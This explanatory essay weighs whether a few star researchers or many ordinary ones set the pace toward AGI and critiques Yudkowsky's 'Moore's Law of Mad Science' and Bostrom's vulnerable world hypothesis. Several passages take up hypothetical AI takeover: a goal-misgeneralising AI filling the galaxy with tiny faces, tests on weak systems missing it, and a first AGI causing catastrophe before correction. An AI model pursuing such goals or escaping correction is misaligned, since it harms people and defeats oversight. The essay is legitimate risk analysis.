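# Whether a few top researchers or many ordinary ones set the pace toward AGI, and the Moore's Law of Mad Science

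## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled human. Some definitions count only work that people would pay for, and some require the system to match the best experts in a field rather than a competent professional. The "frontier" usually means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the research that extends them. Reaching AGI under any of these definitions takes frontier research, and people who follow the field disagree about who can do it.

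The concentration view is that a small number of exceptional people largely determine how fast the frontier moves, so progress would slow markedly if the right few dozen stopped work, even if many competent engineers carried on. The distributed view is that many competent researchers who share results and computing power would move the frontier about as fast without any particular few, because an idea that one person misses this year will occur to someone else next year. Intermediate views are possible, and the right answer may change from one decade to another. The question also bears on danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, half-jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the ability needed to do catastrophic harm falls steadily, so more and more people have it.

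### What goes into AI progress

Talent is only one input to AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models that progress using researchers' labour, data and computing power ("compute"), and divides compute by use. Experiment compute is used to try out ideas, inference compute to run existing AI models that help with the research, and training compute for the large final run that produces a new model.

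Laboratories use labour and experiment compute to develop better algorithms. A better algorithm lets a laboratory reach a given level of capability with less training compute, and Cunningham and colleagues call this saving algorithmic efficiency. Capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data. So far, laboratories have paid for all of these mostly with money from investors rather than customers.

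Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of staffing, salaries and compute use at frontier laboratories. Total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. In 2024, about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went on final training runs. The rest went on experiments, defined broadly as training that did not directly shape a public product.

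Most research compute goes on finding out what works, and research taste is skill at choosing which experiments deserve it. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers told interviewers that the time experiments take to run would hold progress back even if intellectual labour became abundant. They also thought that better design and better choice of projects could get significantly more out of the same compute. This supports the concentration view if only a few people have research taste, but not if most competent researchers can learn it.

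Recent AI progress has come partly from ideas and partly from bigger computers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that half came from software, in which it includes algorithms, data and fine-tuning. The growth rates in Cunningham and colleagues' tables imply a similar share. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and one estimate has algorithmic efficiency growing threefold a year, which gives software a bit over two-fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another estimate in the same table puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would raise the share to about three-fifths.

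### The research production function

Economists describe the link between inputs and progress with a research production function. The usual one goes back to a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, study, with labour as the input, it is

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta} L^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the level of the technology (for AI, the quality of the algorithms), and the left-hand side is its growth rate. *L* is effective labour and θ is a constant. The exponent β captures how much harder further gains become as *A* rises. The exponent λ captures how strongly progress responds to research effort at a given instant. At any one moment *A* hardly changes, so with compute held fixed the formula shrinks to

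$$\text{rate of progress} \propto L^{\lambda}$$

If λ were 1, doubling the labour would double the rate. Most economists who use the formula allow for a λ below 1, and the shortfall is the parallelisation penalty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an older name for λ, the "stepping-on-toes" parameter.

Comparing research with ordinary production shows the reason for the penalty. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory with twice the workers and machines can at least do everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work produce only one result between them, because a second copy of a discovery has almost no value. Extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide the problem into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some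 steps also have to wait for others. Trammell writes that no matter how many engineers join a robot factory, its productivity will not double in ten minutes, because somebody must find, install and test the improvements, probably over several rounds.

If λ is 0.4, for example, doubling a laboratory's staff speeds up its progress by about 32% (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). To progress twice as fast, it would need about 5.7 times the staff.

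The figure of 0.4 comes from a single open-source chess program, Stockfish, whose steady improvement between 2013 and 2024 gave Erdil and colleagues an unusually good record to work with. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, adopted the figure as a weak anchor for research on computer hardware and software. Other modellers use higher values. A calculation in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes λ as 3/4. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with an exponent of 0.8 on labour, but it requires the exponents on labour and compute to add up to 1. The 0.8 is therefore 1 minus the compute exponent, not a separate measurement of how much researchers get in each other's way.

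| Exponent on labour | Where it comes from | Staff doubles | Staff halves | Staff needed to double the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | *GATE*, from Stockfish | +32% | −24% | 5.7 times |
| 0.75 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | +68% | −41% | 2.5 times |
| 0.8 | *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* | +74% | −43% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | No penalty | +100% | −50% | 2 times |

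None of the rows is well enough supported to rely on heavily. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled estimates from across economics, and Erdil and colleagues read the result as fairly strong diminishing returns. But they warn that researchers often don't know what to count as the input. For chess programs, it could be the people working on the leading engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software. They report that in many cases no measure of research input explains the data significantly better than assuming that λ is zero.

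The effect of adding researchers also depends on compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) combines research compute and labour into a single quantity of research effort before applying λ. Adding staff without adding compute therefore speeds progress less than λ alone would suggest. If salaries are a third of research spending and laboratories spend efficiently, doubling the staff raises total effort by only about 26%, before any parallelisation penalty. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on experiment compute alone, partly because that is plausible and partly because it simplifies the algebra. If that were literally true, whoever owned the chips would set the pace, rather than a few top researchers or many ordinary ones. Cunningham and colleagues judge the evidence on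 how far labour can replace compute to be inconclusive.

It seems safest to use the standard formula for moderate changes around present staffing. An exponent of 0.4 makes a thousand researchers only sixteen times as productive as one, which is hard to believe of any real laboratory. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R and D*, a thought experiment about a company with fewer researchers but the same compute, called 0.4 a strong penalty even at the margin, because fifty times the workers would make progress only about five times as fast. Trammell objects that the formula lets progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers, when only a limited number can work productively with today's tools.

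### Where the two views part company

None of this settles the dispute, because *L* stands for effective labour and not for headcount. The two views add people up differently. Imagine a laboratory of a hundred researchers that loses five. If all hundred contribute about equally, *L* falls by 5%, and at λ = 0.4 the rate of progress falls by about 2%. If those five supplied half of the effective labour, *L* falls by half and the rate by 24%. (The numbers are invented, but the gap between them is what the argument is about.)

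Someone who holds the concentration view could go further and argue that the five don't belong in *L*. If they choose the direction for the other ninety-five, they act more like the multiplier θ, and losing them makes everyone else's work less productive.

A heavy parallelisation penalty doesn't by itself favour either side. It means that many new recruits add little, which sounds like the concentration view, but also that a laboratory can lose many ordinary researchers and barely slow down.

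### Two thresholds

The advance threshold is the least ability and knowledge a person or team needs to achieve something no one has yet done in AI. The reproduction threshold is the least they need to repeat what has already been achieved at the frontier.

Mathematics shows the difference. By 1545 mathematicians had published formulas for solving equations of the third and fourth degree, and they spent more than 250 years looking for one for the fifth. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Undergraduates now prove this as coursework, with better tools than Abel had and the enormous advantage of knowing that a proof exists. But many of the problems still open in algebra take years of postgraduate study even to understand. Repeating Abel's proof has become much easier, while proving something new and important in algebra, as he did, has if anything become harder.

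The same two movements can happen together in AI. Economists use the exponent β to represent how easy problems run out. Bloom and colleagues, whose figures appear in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put β at 3.1 for the economy as a whole between 1930 and 2015, assuming no parallelisation penalty. At that value, each doubling of the level of technology takes 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growth at the same pace. The increase seems much smaller for AI algorithms. In a calibration that Cunningham and colleagues call very rough, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so a doubling of efficiency went with a doubling of effort, and effort would still have to keep growing to maintain the pace.

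But β measures how much more work the next step takes, while the advance threshold concerns how able the workers must be. A need for more work could mean that the step takes a larger number of competent people, which fits the distributed view. It could also mean that fewer and fewer people are good enough, and no amount of hiring makes up for that. The production function doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

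Sharing has the opposite effect. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that shared methods and results reduce the work each contributor has to repeat, so progress can speed up even as each new gain takes more effort. Sharing lowers the reproduction threshold most directly, but it can also lower the advance threshold, since a newcomer who inherits good tools starts closer to the frontier.

There is strong evidence that repeating an earlier result gets easier over time, at least in terms of compute. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 successive improvements together made training 33 times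 faster, an average of roughly 4% each. Two of the most active contributors estimated that each one-percent gain took about 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed.

The contest fits the distributed view, but the contestants were chasing a fixed target that somebody else had already reached. *GATE* warns that algorithmic progress may lower the cost of existing capabilities faster than it extends the frontier. Its example is distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. This copies much of what the stronger model can do at far lower cost, but contributes less to anything new. Even if the compute for a training run costs a hundredth of what it did, the run may still need a team with the skill to set it up.

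### The refusal pool, and what depends on the answer

The refusal pool is the set of people who are able to take a given next step and who could delay or prevent it if enough of them refused. The pool for the next discovery shrinks when the advance threshold rises faster than training and better tools can lift people over it, while the pool for repeating the last discovery grows as the reproduction threshold falls. A few hundred people might be able to take some step this year and tens of thousands might be able to repeat it a few years later, so claiming that "anyone could do it" or "only a handful could" means little until someone names the step.

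Forecasters need to know which view is right. *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a research note that shares two authors with Cunningham and colleagues' paper, gives two reasons for studying these models, which are to predict capabilities and to know whether to expect an acceleration. The note comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. If the distributed view is right, a forecaster can predict much of the pace by counting people and chips (and, increasingly, AI systems that do research themselves). Staff growth of two- to threefold a year, at λ = 0.4, would raise the rate of algorithmic progress by 32% to 55% a year, before accounting for problems getting harder. If the concentration view is right, that count is misleading, because most of the new staff contribute very little to advancing the frontier. The forecaster should instead watch a small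 group of people and what they choose to work on, and should expect less steady progress.

The answer matters more personally to a researcher who thinks AGI is dangerous and is considering refusing to work on it. In the imaginary laboratory above, five refusals reduce the rate of algorithmic progress by either 2% or 24%. If algorithms account for only half of overall progress, as Forethought assume, and compute keeps growing regardless, overall progress slows by about 1% or 12%. Both figures assume that nobody replaces the people who refuse. On the distributed view, somebody competent soon would, so refusing would cause a short delay at most. On the concentration view, there might be no replacement of the same quality, and a few refusals could then delay a discovery for years, though they would do much less to prevent others from repeating it once someone had made it.

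## What the Moore's Law of Mad Science says

Yudkowsky proposed the law in the twelfth section of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, writing that every eighteen months "the minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world drops by one point". He drafted the paper in August 2006 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The final version appeared in 2008 as a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

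The name parodies Moore's Law, which originally described the number of components on a computer chip. People often use the law to mean that computing power doubles every 18 months. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, puts this growth at 60% a year, which has made computers roughly ten billion times more powerful over several decades.

Yudkowsky brings up the law while discussing which dangerous technologies should arrive first. He compares AI with molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. He sees a drawback in nanotechnology arriving first, because it could produce enormously powerful computers. These would make AI easier to build, but would not help in building Friendly AI, his term for AI whose goals do not include harming people. He would therefore prefer Friendly AI to come first, since it could then help people handle nanotechnology.

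Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, calls the law a "serious-joke". The numbers are the joke, and he never tries to justify them. The serious part is an argument about hardware from earlier in the chapter.

### Hardware in place of understanding

Some forecasters estimate how much computing power AGI needs and then work out when computers will have it. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's processing power and memory and predicted that cheap machines would have the required hardware in the 2020s.

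Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong way to look at it. He doesn't believe that AGI requires any fixed amount of hardware, because the amount depends on how well the builders understand intelligence. He suggests thinking instead of a minimum level of understanding, which falls as hardware improves. If *C* is the available computing power and *K* is what the researchers understand, they succeed when

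$$K \geq K_{\min}(C)$$

and *K*<sub>min</sub> gets smaller as *C* grows. Researchers who understood minds very well could build one on a modest computer, while researchers with only a vague idea would need an enormous one.

Natural selection is his limiting case. It produced human intelligence with no understanding, through random mutations and the survival of whichever ones helped, and used a vast amount of brute-force computation to do so.

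This example shows only that the required understanding falls to zero at some amount of computing power, which may be more than anyone can ever afford. It doesn't show how steeply the requirement falls before that point. Yudkowsky accepts something close to this in his 2021 essay, where he says that the timing of AGI depends on the growth of computing power, the growth of knowledge, and the function that links the two. He thinks people know almost nothing about that function. By his account, Moravec's 1988 book predicted supercomputers that could do ten trillion operations per second by 2010, and one existed by 2008. But Moravec was wrong to think that this would be enough for human-level AI at around the same time.

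Events since 2008 give better evidence for the argument. Today's language models are neural networks trained with backpropagation, a decades-old method of adjusting a network's connections to reduce its errors. In the chapter, Yudkowsky likened early researchers' hopes for such networks to alchemy. Networks of this general kind have since become very capable, largely because people trained them with far more computing power, and researchers still understand only part of how they work. This supports what he wrote about hardware, but it makes his comparison with alchemy look less apt.

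However, it doesn't follow that less able people can now build the best systems. A frontier laboratory may need less theory of how minds work than Yudkowsky expected, since hardware has partly replaced that expertise, but using the hardware requires people who can keep thousands of chips working together for months and notice when a training run is going wrong. The law wrongly equates a fall in the understanding of minds that builders need with a fall in the intelligence they need.

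Yudkowsky also claims that better hardware doesn't help with safety. More computing power makes it easier to use brute force and to combine poorly understood techniques, but he sees no obvious reason why it would make an AI Friendly. He thinks it would be acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendliness, or to succeed at both, but better hardware makes it easier to succeed at AI without Friendliness.

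Safety researchers also use computing power, to test AI systems and study their inner workings, so this claim seems too strong. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests a reply, which is that tests on a weak system may not reveal what a much stronger one would do. His example is an AI that has learned its goals from pictures of smiling people. While it is weak, it can pursue those goals only by making people smile, but once it is powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with tiny model faces. More computing power would allow more tests of the weak system, but they might all miss the problem.

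*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap* also argues that a limit on hardware could rule out an AGI that behaves ethically while still allowing one that doesn't. Deleting some of what the smallest possible ethical AGI needs in order to behave ethically would leave a smaller AGI that runs on less hardware.

### The arithmetic

If *T*<sub>0</sub> is the minimum IQ at the start and *t* is the number of years since then, the law says that

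$$T(t) = T_0 - \frac{t}{1.5}$$

The table turns this into a number of people, assuming that IQ has a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that the world has 8 billion people. The starting threshold of 160 is arbitrary.

| Minimum IQ | Years from the start | People above it | Growth over the previous 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 250,000 | |
| 150 | 15 | 3.4 million | 13.5 times |
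| 140 | 30 | 31 million | 8.9 times |
| 130 | 45 | 180 million | 5.9 times |
| 120 | 60 | 730 million | 4.0 times |
| 110 | 75 | 2.0 billion | 2.8 times |

The threshold falls steadily, but each one-point drop expands the pool of people above it by a smaller proportion than the last. A fall from 160 to 159 adds about a third to the pool, while a fall from 120 to 119 adds only about an eighth. This should discourage anyone hoping that refusal will work, because the pool grows fastest, in proportion, while it is still small enough for refusal to have a chance.

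*Open problems in the law of mad science*, a forum post about the law's gaps, raises the question of whether population size matters. By the same arithmetic, it does, but not very much. Doubling the world's population would double the number of people above a threshold of 160. Lowering the threshold by two and a half points would have the same effect, and at Yudkowsky's rate that takes less than four years.

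Computing power in the popular version of Moore's Law also doubles every 18 months, so the Moore's Law of Mad Science amounts to a drop of one IQ point per doubling. A ten-point drop takes ten doublings, or about a thousand times as much computing power. The ten-billion-fold improvement that Princeton CITP describes would lower the threshold by 33 points. Yudkowsky's rate is therefore fairly modest, and it fits his doubt, elsewhere in the chapter, that a thousandfold increase in hardware would produce anything like a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

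It is possible to put numbers on the claim about safety as well. Suppose that building AGI and building it safely both take an IQ of 160 today, and that better hardware lowers only the first requirement. After 15 years, 3.4 million people could build AGI but only 250,000 of them could do it safely. More than nine in ten of those able to build it would then be unable to make it safe. (These starting points are invented too, and nobody has shown that the two requirements were ever equal.)

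These headcounts are not very reliable at the top of the range. Publishers of IQ tests usually set the scores by testing a few thousand people. In a sample of 3,000, the expected number of people above 160 is about 0.1, so a score that high is mostly an extrapolation from the rest of the curve. Small errors in the assumptions also matter far more there. If the standard deviation were 16 instead of 15, the number above 160 would rise from 250,000 to about 700,000, but the number above 110 would rise by only 5%. The real distribution may not be normal so far from the mean. The 8 billion also include small children and many adults who have never had the chance to study a science.

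### Whether IQ is the right measure

IQ is a crude measure of what someone needs to build a dangerous technology. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky contrasts a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, and lists enthusiasm, social skills, education and rationality among the other abilities that help people succeed. An AGI project would surely need several of these.

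In the chapter, Yudkowsky also warns against taking IQ too seriously. He separates general intelligence, which all humans have and other species lack, from the small differences between people that IQ tests measure. On a scale from amoeba to human, he puts everyone from the village idiot to Einstein inside one small dot, which includes the whole range in the table above.

The natural reply is that IQ stands for whatever scarce ability the task requires. The law would still work if it referred to machine learning skill, provided that some people have more of this skill than others and the amount required keeps falling. Using IQ as the stand-in also has some basis, since, as Yudkowsky notes, scores on different tests correlate with each other and with outcomes such as lifetime income.

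This keeps the idea plausible but doesn't justify the arithmetic, because nobody knows how skill at building AGI is distributed among 8 billion people. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge picked up from colleagues, so a brilliant person who has never worked near a large training run may be further from being able to build AGI than a merely good engineer who has.

### Whether the rate is constant, or measurable

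The rate cannot have been constant for very long. *open problems in the law of mad science* compares Alhazen, who studied optics in the eleventh century, with Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the twentieth, and calls it absurd to suppose that both faced the same rate. They lived about 900 years apart, and at one IQ point every 18 months, the minimum would have fallen by 600 points in that time.

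The present rate is no easier to measure, because nobody has ever destroyed the world, so there are no data on how clever a person must be to do it. The starting point is also unknown, an objection Yudkowsky raises to his own law in the 2021 essay. Even if aliens assured everyone that the law was exactly true, he says, people couldn't use it to predict when the Earth would be destroyed, because they wouldn't know the minimum IQ now or at any future time.

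The number of people above the minimum IQ depends heavily on its starting value, which the law does not specify. Under the law, the minimum has fallen by about 13 points in the twenty years since the 2006 draft. If it was 200 then, it is now 187, and the normal curve puts a few dozen people above it. If it was 150, it is now 137, and more than 50 million people are above it.

It is also unclear what drives the rate. *open problems in the law of mad science* suggests that it is mostly economic growth, and asks whether people who worry about the law should therefore oppose growth, even though growth lifts people out of poverty. Yudkowsky's argument is more narrowly about computing power. But training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, much faster than Moore's Law. If the threshold fell one IQ point each time compute doubled, it would have fallen by three or more points every 18 months.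 Much of that growth came from companies spending more on chips, so it lowered the threshold only for those who could pay.

Defenders of the law can drop its claim about how fast the world gets easier to destroy and keep the claim that it does get easier. Yudkowsky does this himself when he says that people could learn from the law that they had a serious problem, but not when it would become an emergency. This is sensible, but the weaker claim still needs an argument, because vaccines, police forces and computer security all make the world harder to destroy. He answers that attack usually takes less sophistication than defence. People had guns for centuries before they had bullet-proof vests, used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine, and still have no shield against a nuclear explosion.

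His smallpox example also supports the opposing view, because vaccination eventually wiped out the disease. Defenders do sometimes catch up, but they couldn't after an attack that destroyed the world, so a temporary advantage would be enough for such an attacker.

Princeton CITP's blog raises a different doubt. It argues that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing has been a big deal but has not fundamentally changed human existence, because people have to find ways to turn computing power into things they value. The same might be true of things they fear. This is a good reason not to expect harm to grow as fast as hardware, but the law doesn't assume that it does. Under the law, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by only one point per doubling, which is already a very slow return on exponential growth.

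### Money, materials and teams

A person with a good education in physics can learn roughly how a nuclear bomb works, but cannot buy the enriched uranium. If materials are the scarce input, a fall in the minimum IQ changes very little, because the additional people who are clever enough still can't get them. The same is true when money is scarce. Someone who could design a better training run than any frontier laboratory is no danger without the chips to run it on.

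Yudkowsky thinks AI is an exception. Governments control nuclear weapons mainly by controlling plutonium and enriched uranium, but computers are already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, and he argues that the world lacks only the knowledge to build dangerous AI. He asks readers to imagine that cars and ships had already run on small amounts of enriched uranium before the physicist Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, he doubted that any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long on a planet already full of computers.

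This reply is weaker now than it was in 2008, because the most capable AI systems come from companies with very large collections of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than wristwatches. MIRI itself has changed its emphasis. According to *The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, it has suggested restricting chips made with manufacturing processes of 28 nanometres or smaller, or hardware that can do at least 15,840 trillion calculations per second. If hardware does replace understanding, limiting hardware is the obvious way to stop the threshold from falling.

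But such limits may not hold for ever. The proposed ceiling is about 1,600 times the ten trillion operations per second that Moravec thought would match a human brain. If he was roughly right, somebody with good enough algorithms could build AGI on a machine far below the limit. Yudkowsky also points out that laptops eventually become as powerful as earlier supercomputers, although that depends on manufacturers continuing to make faster chips and being free to sell them. It seems that a lack of materials now holds back most people clever enough to be dangerous, and that better algorithms are slowly weakening this protection.

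The law refers to one person's IQ, but hundreds of people work on a frontier model, and a hundred people with IQs of 130 can do many things that one person with an IQ of 160 could not do in a lifetime. The law can be restated in terms of the smallest and least able team that could destroy the world, but such a team is less frightening than the joke's mad scientist, who works alone. A government is more likely to notice a team, because it needs salaries, managers and some way to keep its members from leaving or talking to the press.

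### From building AGI to destroying the world

Most people who can build AGI don't want to destroy anything. If destruction required intent, the pool would contain only the few people with both the ability and the intent, and the headcounts above would be far too high.

Yudkowsky worries mostly about mistakes. In the 2006 draft he writes that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but many might press one if they were confident it did something else. He imagines researchers who put together an AI from methods that work, without deeply understanding the whole, and who believe without good reason that it will be friendly. On this view, a well-meaning laboratory could cause a catastrophe as terrorists could, so a falling threshold is dangerous even if everyone has good intentions.

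This treats building AGI as almost the same as destroying the world, which assumes that the first AGI could do catastrophic damage on its own before anyone could correct it. In the chapter, Yudkowsky also considers that the first AGI might not be able to do that much damage. Researchers could then learn from each other's mistakes, and a majority of Friendly AIs might protect people from a few bad ones. He thinks sudden jumps in AI's intelligence are more likely than not, but says he can't calculate this from any confirmed theory.

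Someone who expects slower progress can therefore accept everything he says about hardware and still reject the law as he wrote it. The minimum IQ needed to build AGI might fall every year while the minimum needed to destroy the world stayed the same, because other people would have AGIs that could be used to stop an attempt.

The law's wording covers every way of destroying the world, but the hardware argument is about AI. Making a dangerous virus, for example, requires laboratory skills and biological materials as well as computing power, and the chapter doesn't show that the ability required for this falls by a point every 18 months, or at any particular rate.

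### Which threshold is falling

The law could describe the threshold for making an advance or the threshold for reproducing one. Taken literally, it must describe the first, since nobody has yet destroyed the world or, by most definitions, built AGI. But the clearest evidence of falling requirements, such as the cheaper training of GPT-2, comes from repeating earlier work, and the builders of the first AGI will have much less to copy.

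Better hardware could still lower the advance threshold. Faster chips let researchers try more ideas and use crude methods that would once have been hopeless. But Yudkowsky gives no way to tell whether these gains outweigh the growing difficulty of the remaining problems.

He doesn't expect ordinary people to get there first in any case. Moore's Law makes it easier to build AI without Friendliness, he writes, but "thankfully not easy". He expects several groups to put tremendous effort into building AGI, and one of them to succeed soon after tremendous effort is enough. The first AGI would then come from a large and determined project, long before the minimum IQ had fallen to anything like the average. (What he thinks of the ability of ordinary AGI researchers is a separate matter.)

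The law matters most if the first AGI exists and hasn't caused a disaster, because if it destroys the world, further drops in the reproduction threshold make no difference. Otherwise, the threshold keeps falling, and each year more groups can build their own version without whatever kept the original safe.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book in which the law appeared, proposed a similar idea in his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn mostly white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and some grey ones, whose effects are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation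 of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first becomes much better at policing individuals and governing itself globally.

Bostrom's best-known illustration is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear bomb takes materials that are very hard to produce, but physicists couldn't be sure of this until they had worked out the details. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could release atomic energy by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments couldn't realistically ban glass, metal and electricity. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, that would be 8,000 people today. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about cars that run on uranium is similar.

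*open problems in the law of mad science* calls the law "a bit stronger" than the hypothesis. It reads Bostrom as asking what would happen if nuclear weapons cost a dollar and fitted in a pocket, whereas the law claims that their price and size are in fact dropping. This seems right, if incomplete. The law gives a direction and a rate, and the hypothesis gives neither. The minimum IQ could stay the same for a century and then collapse in one afternoon when somebody discovered an easy way to make a nuclear weapon, which would refute the law but confirm the hypothesis.

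However, the law doesn't strictly imply the hypothesis. It is about what people are able to do, and devastation also requires that somebody does it, deliberately or by accident, and that nobody stops them. Both are fairly safe assumptions if the threshold keeps falling. From a starting IQ of 160, it would reach 100 after 90 years, and half of all people could then destroy the world. Bostrom's hypothesis also covers dangers that don't depend on individual ability, such as a weapon that gives powerful states a strong reason to strike first.

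The hypothesis is easier to defend than Yudkowsky's law because it claims less. The objections to IQ and to the 18-month rate don't undermine it, and someone who regards the law as only a joke can still take the hypothesis seriously. It also shows more clearly when refusal could work. Before anyone discovered easy nukes, the few physicists close to the discovery could have delayed it by keeping quiet or working on something else, but a week after publication, everyone with a sheet of glass would have had to refuse to build one.

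## The case that a few people move the frontier

The concentration view usually rests on three claims: some researchers achieve far more than others, a laboratory can't replace its best people with a larger number of good ones, and compute for experiments is so scarce that progress depends heavily on who chooses the experiments. The argument needs all three. If ten good researchers could do the work of one star, for example, a laboratory that lost its star could keep up its pace by hiring ten of them, though its wage bill would be larger.

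### Unequal output

AI researchers become famous for a few results. Wei says in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that the best five works of a career are what count. He writes that a researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing something seminal every few years, such as the best model or a widely used benchmark. He knows a top AI researcher who he thinks would probably fail a basic coding interview.

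But researchers of equal ability can have unequal records. If a thousand equally able researchers each take on ten ambitious projects, and each project has a 1% chance of being seminal, about 96 of the researchers will produce all the seminal work by chance.

Luck explains repeated success less well. Only about four of the thousand would have two or more seminal results by luck, and the chance that anyone would have three is roughly one in nine. Yet AI does have such people, including Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, an influential method of machine translation in 2014, and then the early GPT models at OpenAI. But early success also brings better colleagues and more compute, which make later success more likely. Researchers' ability seems to vary a lot, but probably less than their records do.

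### Whether numbers can replace the best

*The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares AI research with the 100-metre sprint, where no number of slower runners can stand in for the fastest. In its example, a laboratory can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets insights from three of the ten, and a "merely very good" researcher gets them from two. Hiring more of the very good researchers hardly helps, because they get the same two insights.

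The last step is open to doubt. The researchers would end up with the same two insights only if they thought alike, and a varied group might propose experiments that the superstar would never consider. Even so, the laboratory has only ten slots, so somebody still has to pick the good proposals from a longer list.

Extra people can also do much of the work in AI research. Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, even for senior people. Six stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that these took little time compared with carrying out the ideas. A laboratory short of staff can therefore gain from hiring competent engineers. However, if choosing what to do takes so little time, one person can do it for many others,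 so a few people could matter a great deal in a laboratory of thousands.

The stars may also be able to replace each other. Epoch AI describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty in which researchers search for ideas independently, and the value of adding another researcher of the same quality falls exponentially. A laboratory with fifty stars might then lose little if one left, even if no number of ordinary researchers could replace all fifty. The effect of one star's refusal would therefore depend as much on how many stars there are as on how good they are.

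### Research taste and scarce compute

Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* claims that AI laboratories are held back by a lack of compute for experiments rather than a lack of researchers. If so, whoever chooses the experiments has a lot of influence. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about testing AI systems for skill at choosing experiments, calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier".

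Suppose two teams can each run ten large experiments a year. One picks ideas that succeed 30% of the time, and the other picks ideas that succeed 10% of the time.

| | Team that picks at 30% | Team that picks at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected successes in a year | 3 | 1 |
| Chance of no success at all | 3% | 35% |
| Chance of three or more | 62% | 7% |
| Experiments needed to expect three successes | 10 | 30 |

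The weaker team needs three times the compute to keep up. More staff with the same judgement wouldn't help, since the team could still run only ten experiments. The difference also compounds. If each success makes the algorithms 10% more efficient, after ten years the stronger team's algorithms will be about 17 times as efficient as at the start and the weaker team's about 2.6 times.

The weaker team can narrow the gap by testing ideas in small experiments first. Suppose that these experiments pass 90% of the good ideas and only 20% of the bad ones. A third of the ideas that pass will be good, which is slightly better than the stronger team did by judgement alone. The weaker team needs about 37 small experiments to fill its ten large slots, and competent engineers can run them. If the stronger team does the same, 66% of the ideas that pass will be good, but its advantage shrinks from threefold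 to twofold.

This works only if small experiments predict the results of large ones. If half of the bad ideas pass the small experiments, the weaker team's success rate rises from 10% to just 17%. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that appears in the comments on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas said that changes that help at small scale can do harm at large scale. He said researchers have long lists of ideas, and the hard part is deciding which ones to pursue with very imperfect information. This is good evidence that taste matters in practice, though he was describing his own job.

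Compute may be less scarce than the argument requires. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) reports some informal polls of researchers. In a Twitter poll with 185 answers, the median respondent expected ten times the compute to speed up their research by a factor of between 1.2 and 2. Six AI safety researchers were asked how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60% of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for frontier researchers, who rely on compute more. These estimates would make compute a serious constraint but far from the only one, and a team with many other things slowing it down gains less from choosing its experiments perfectly.

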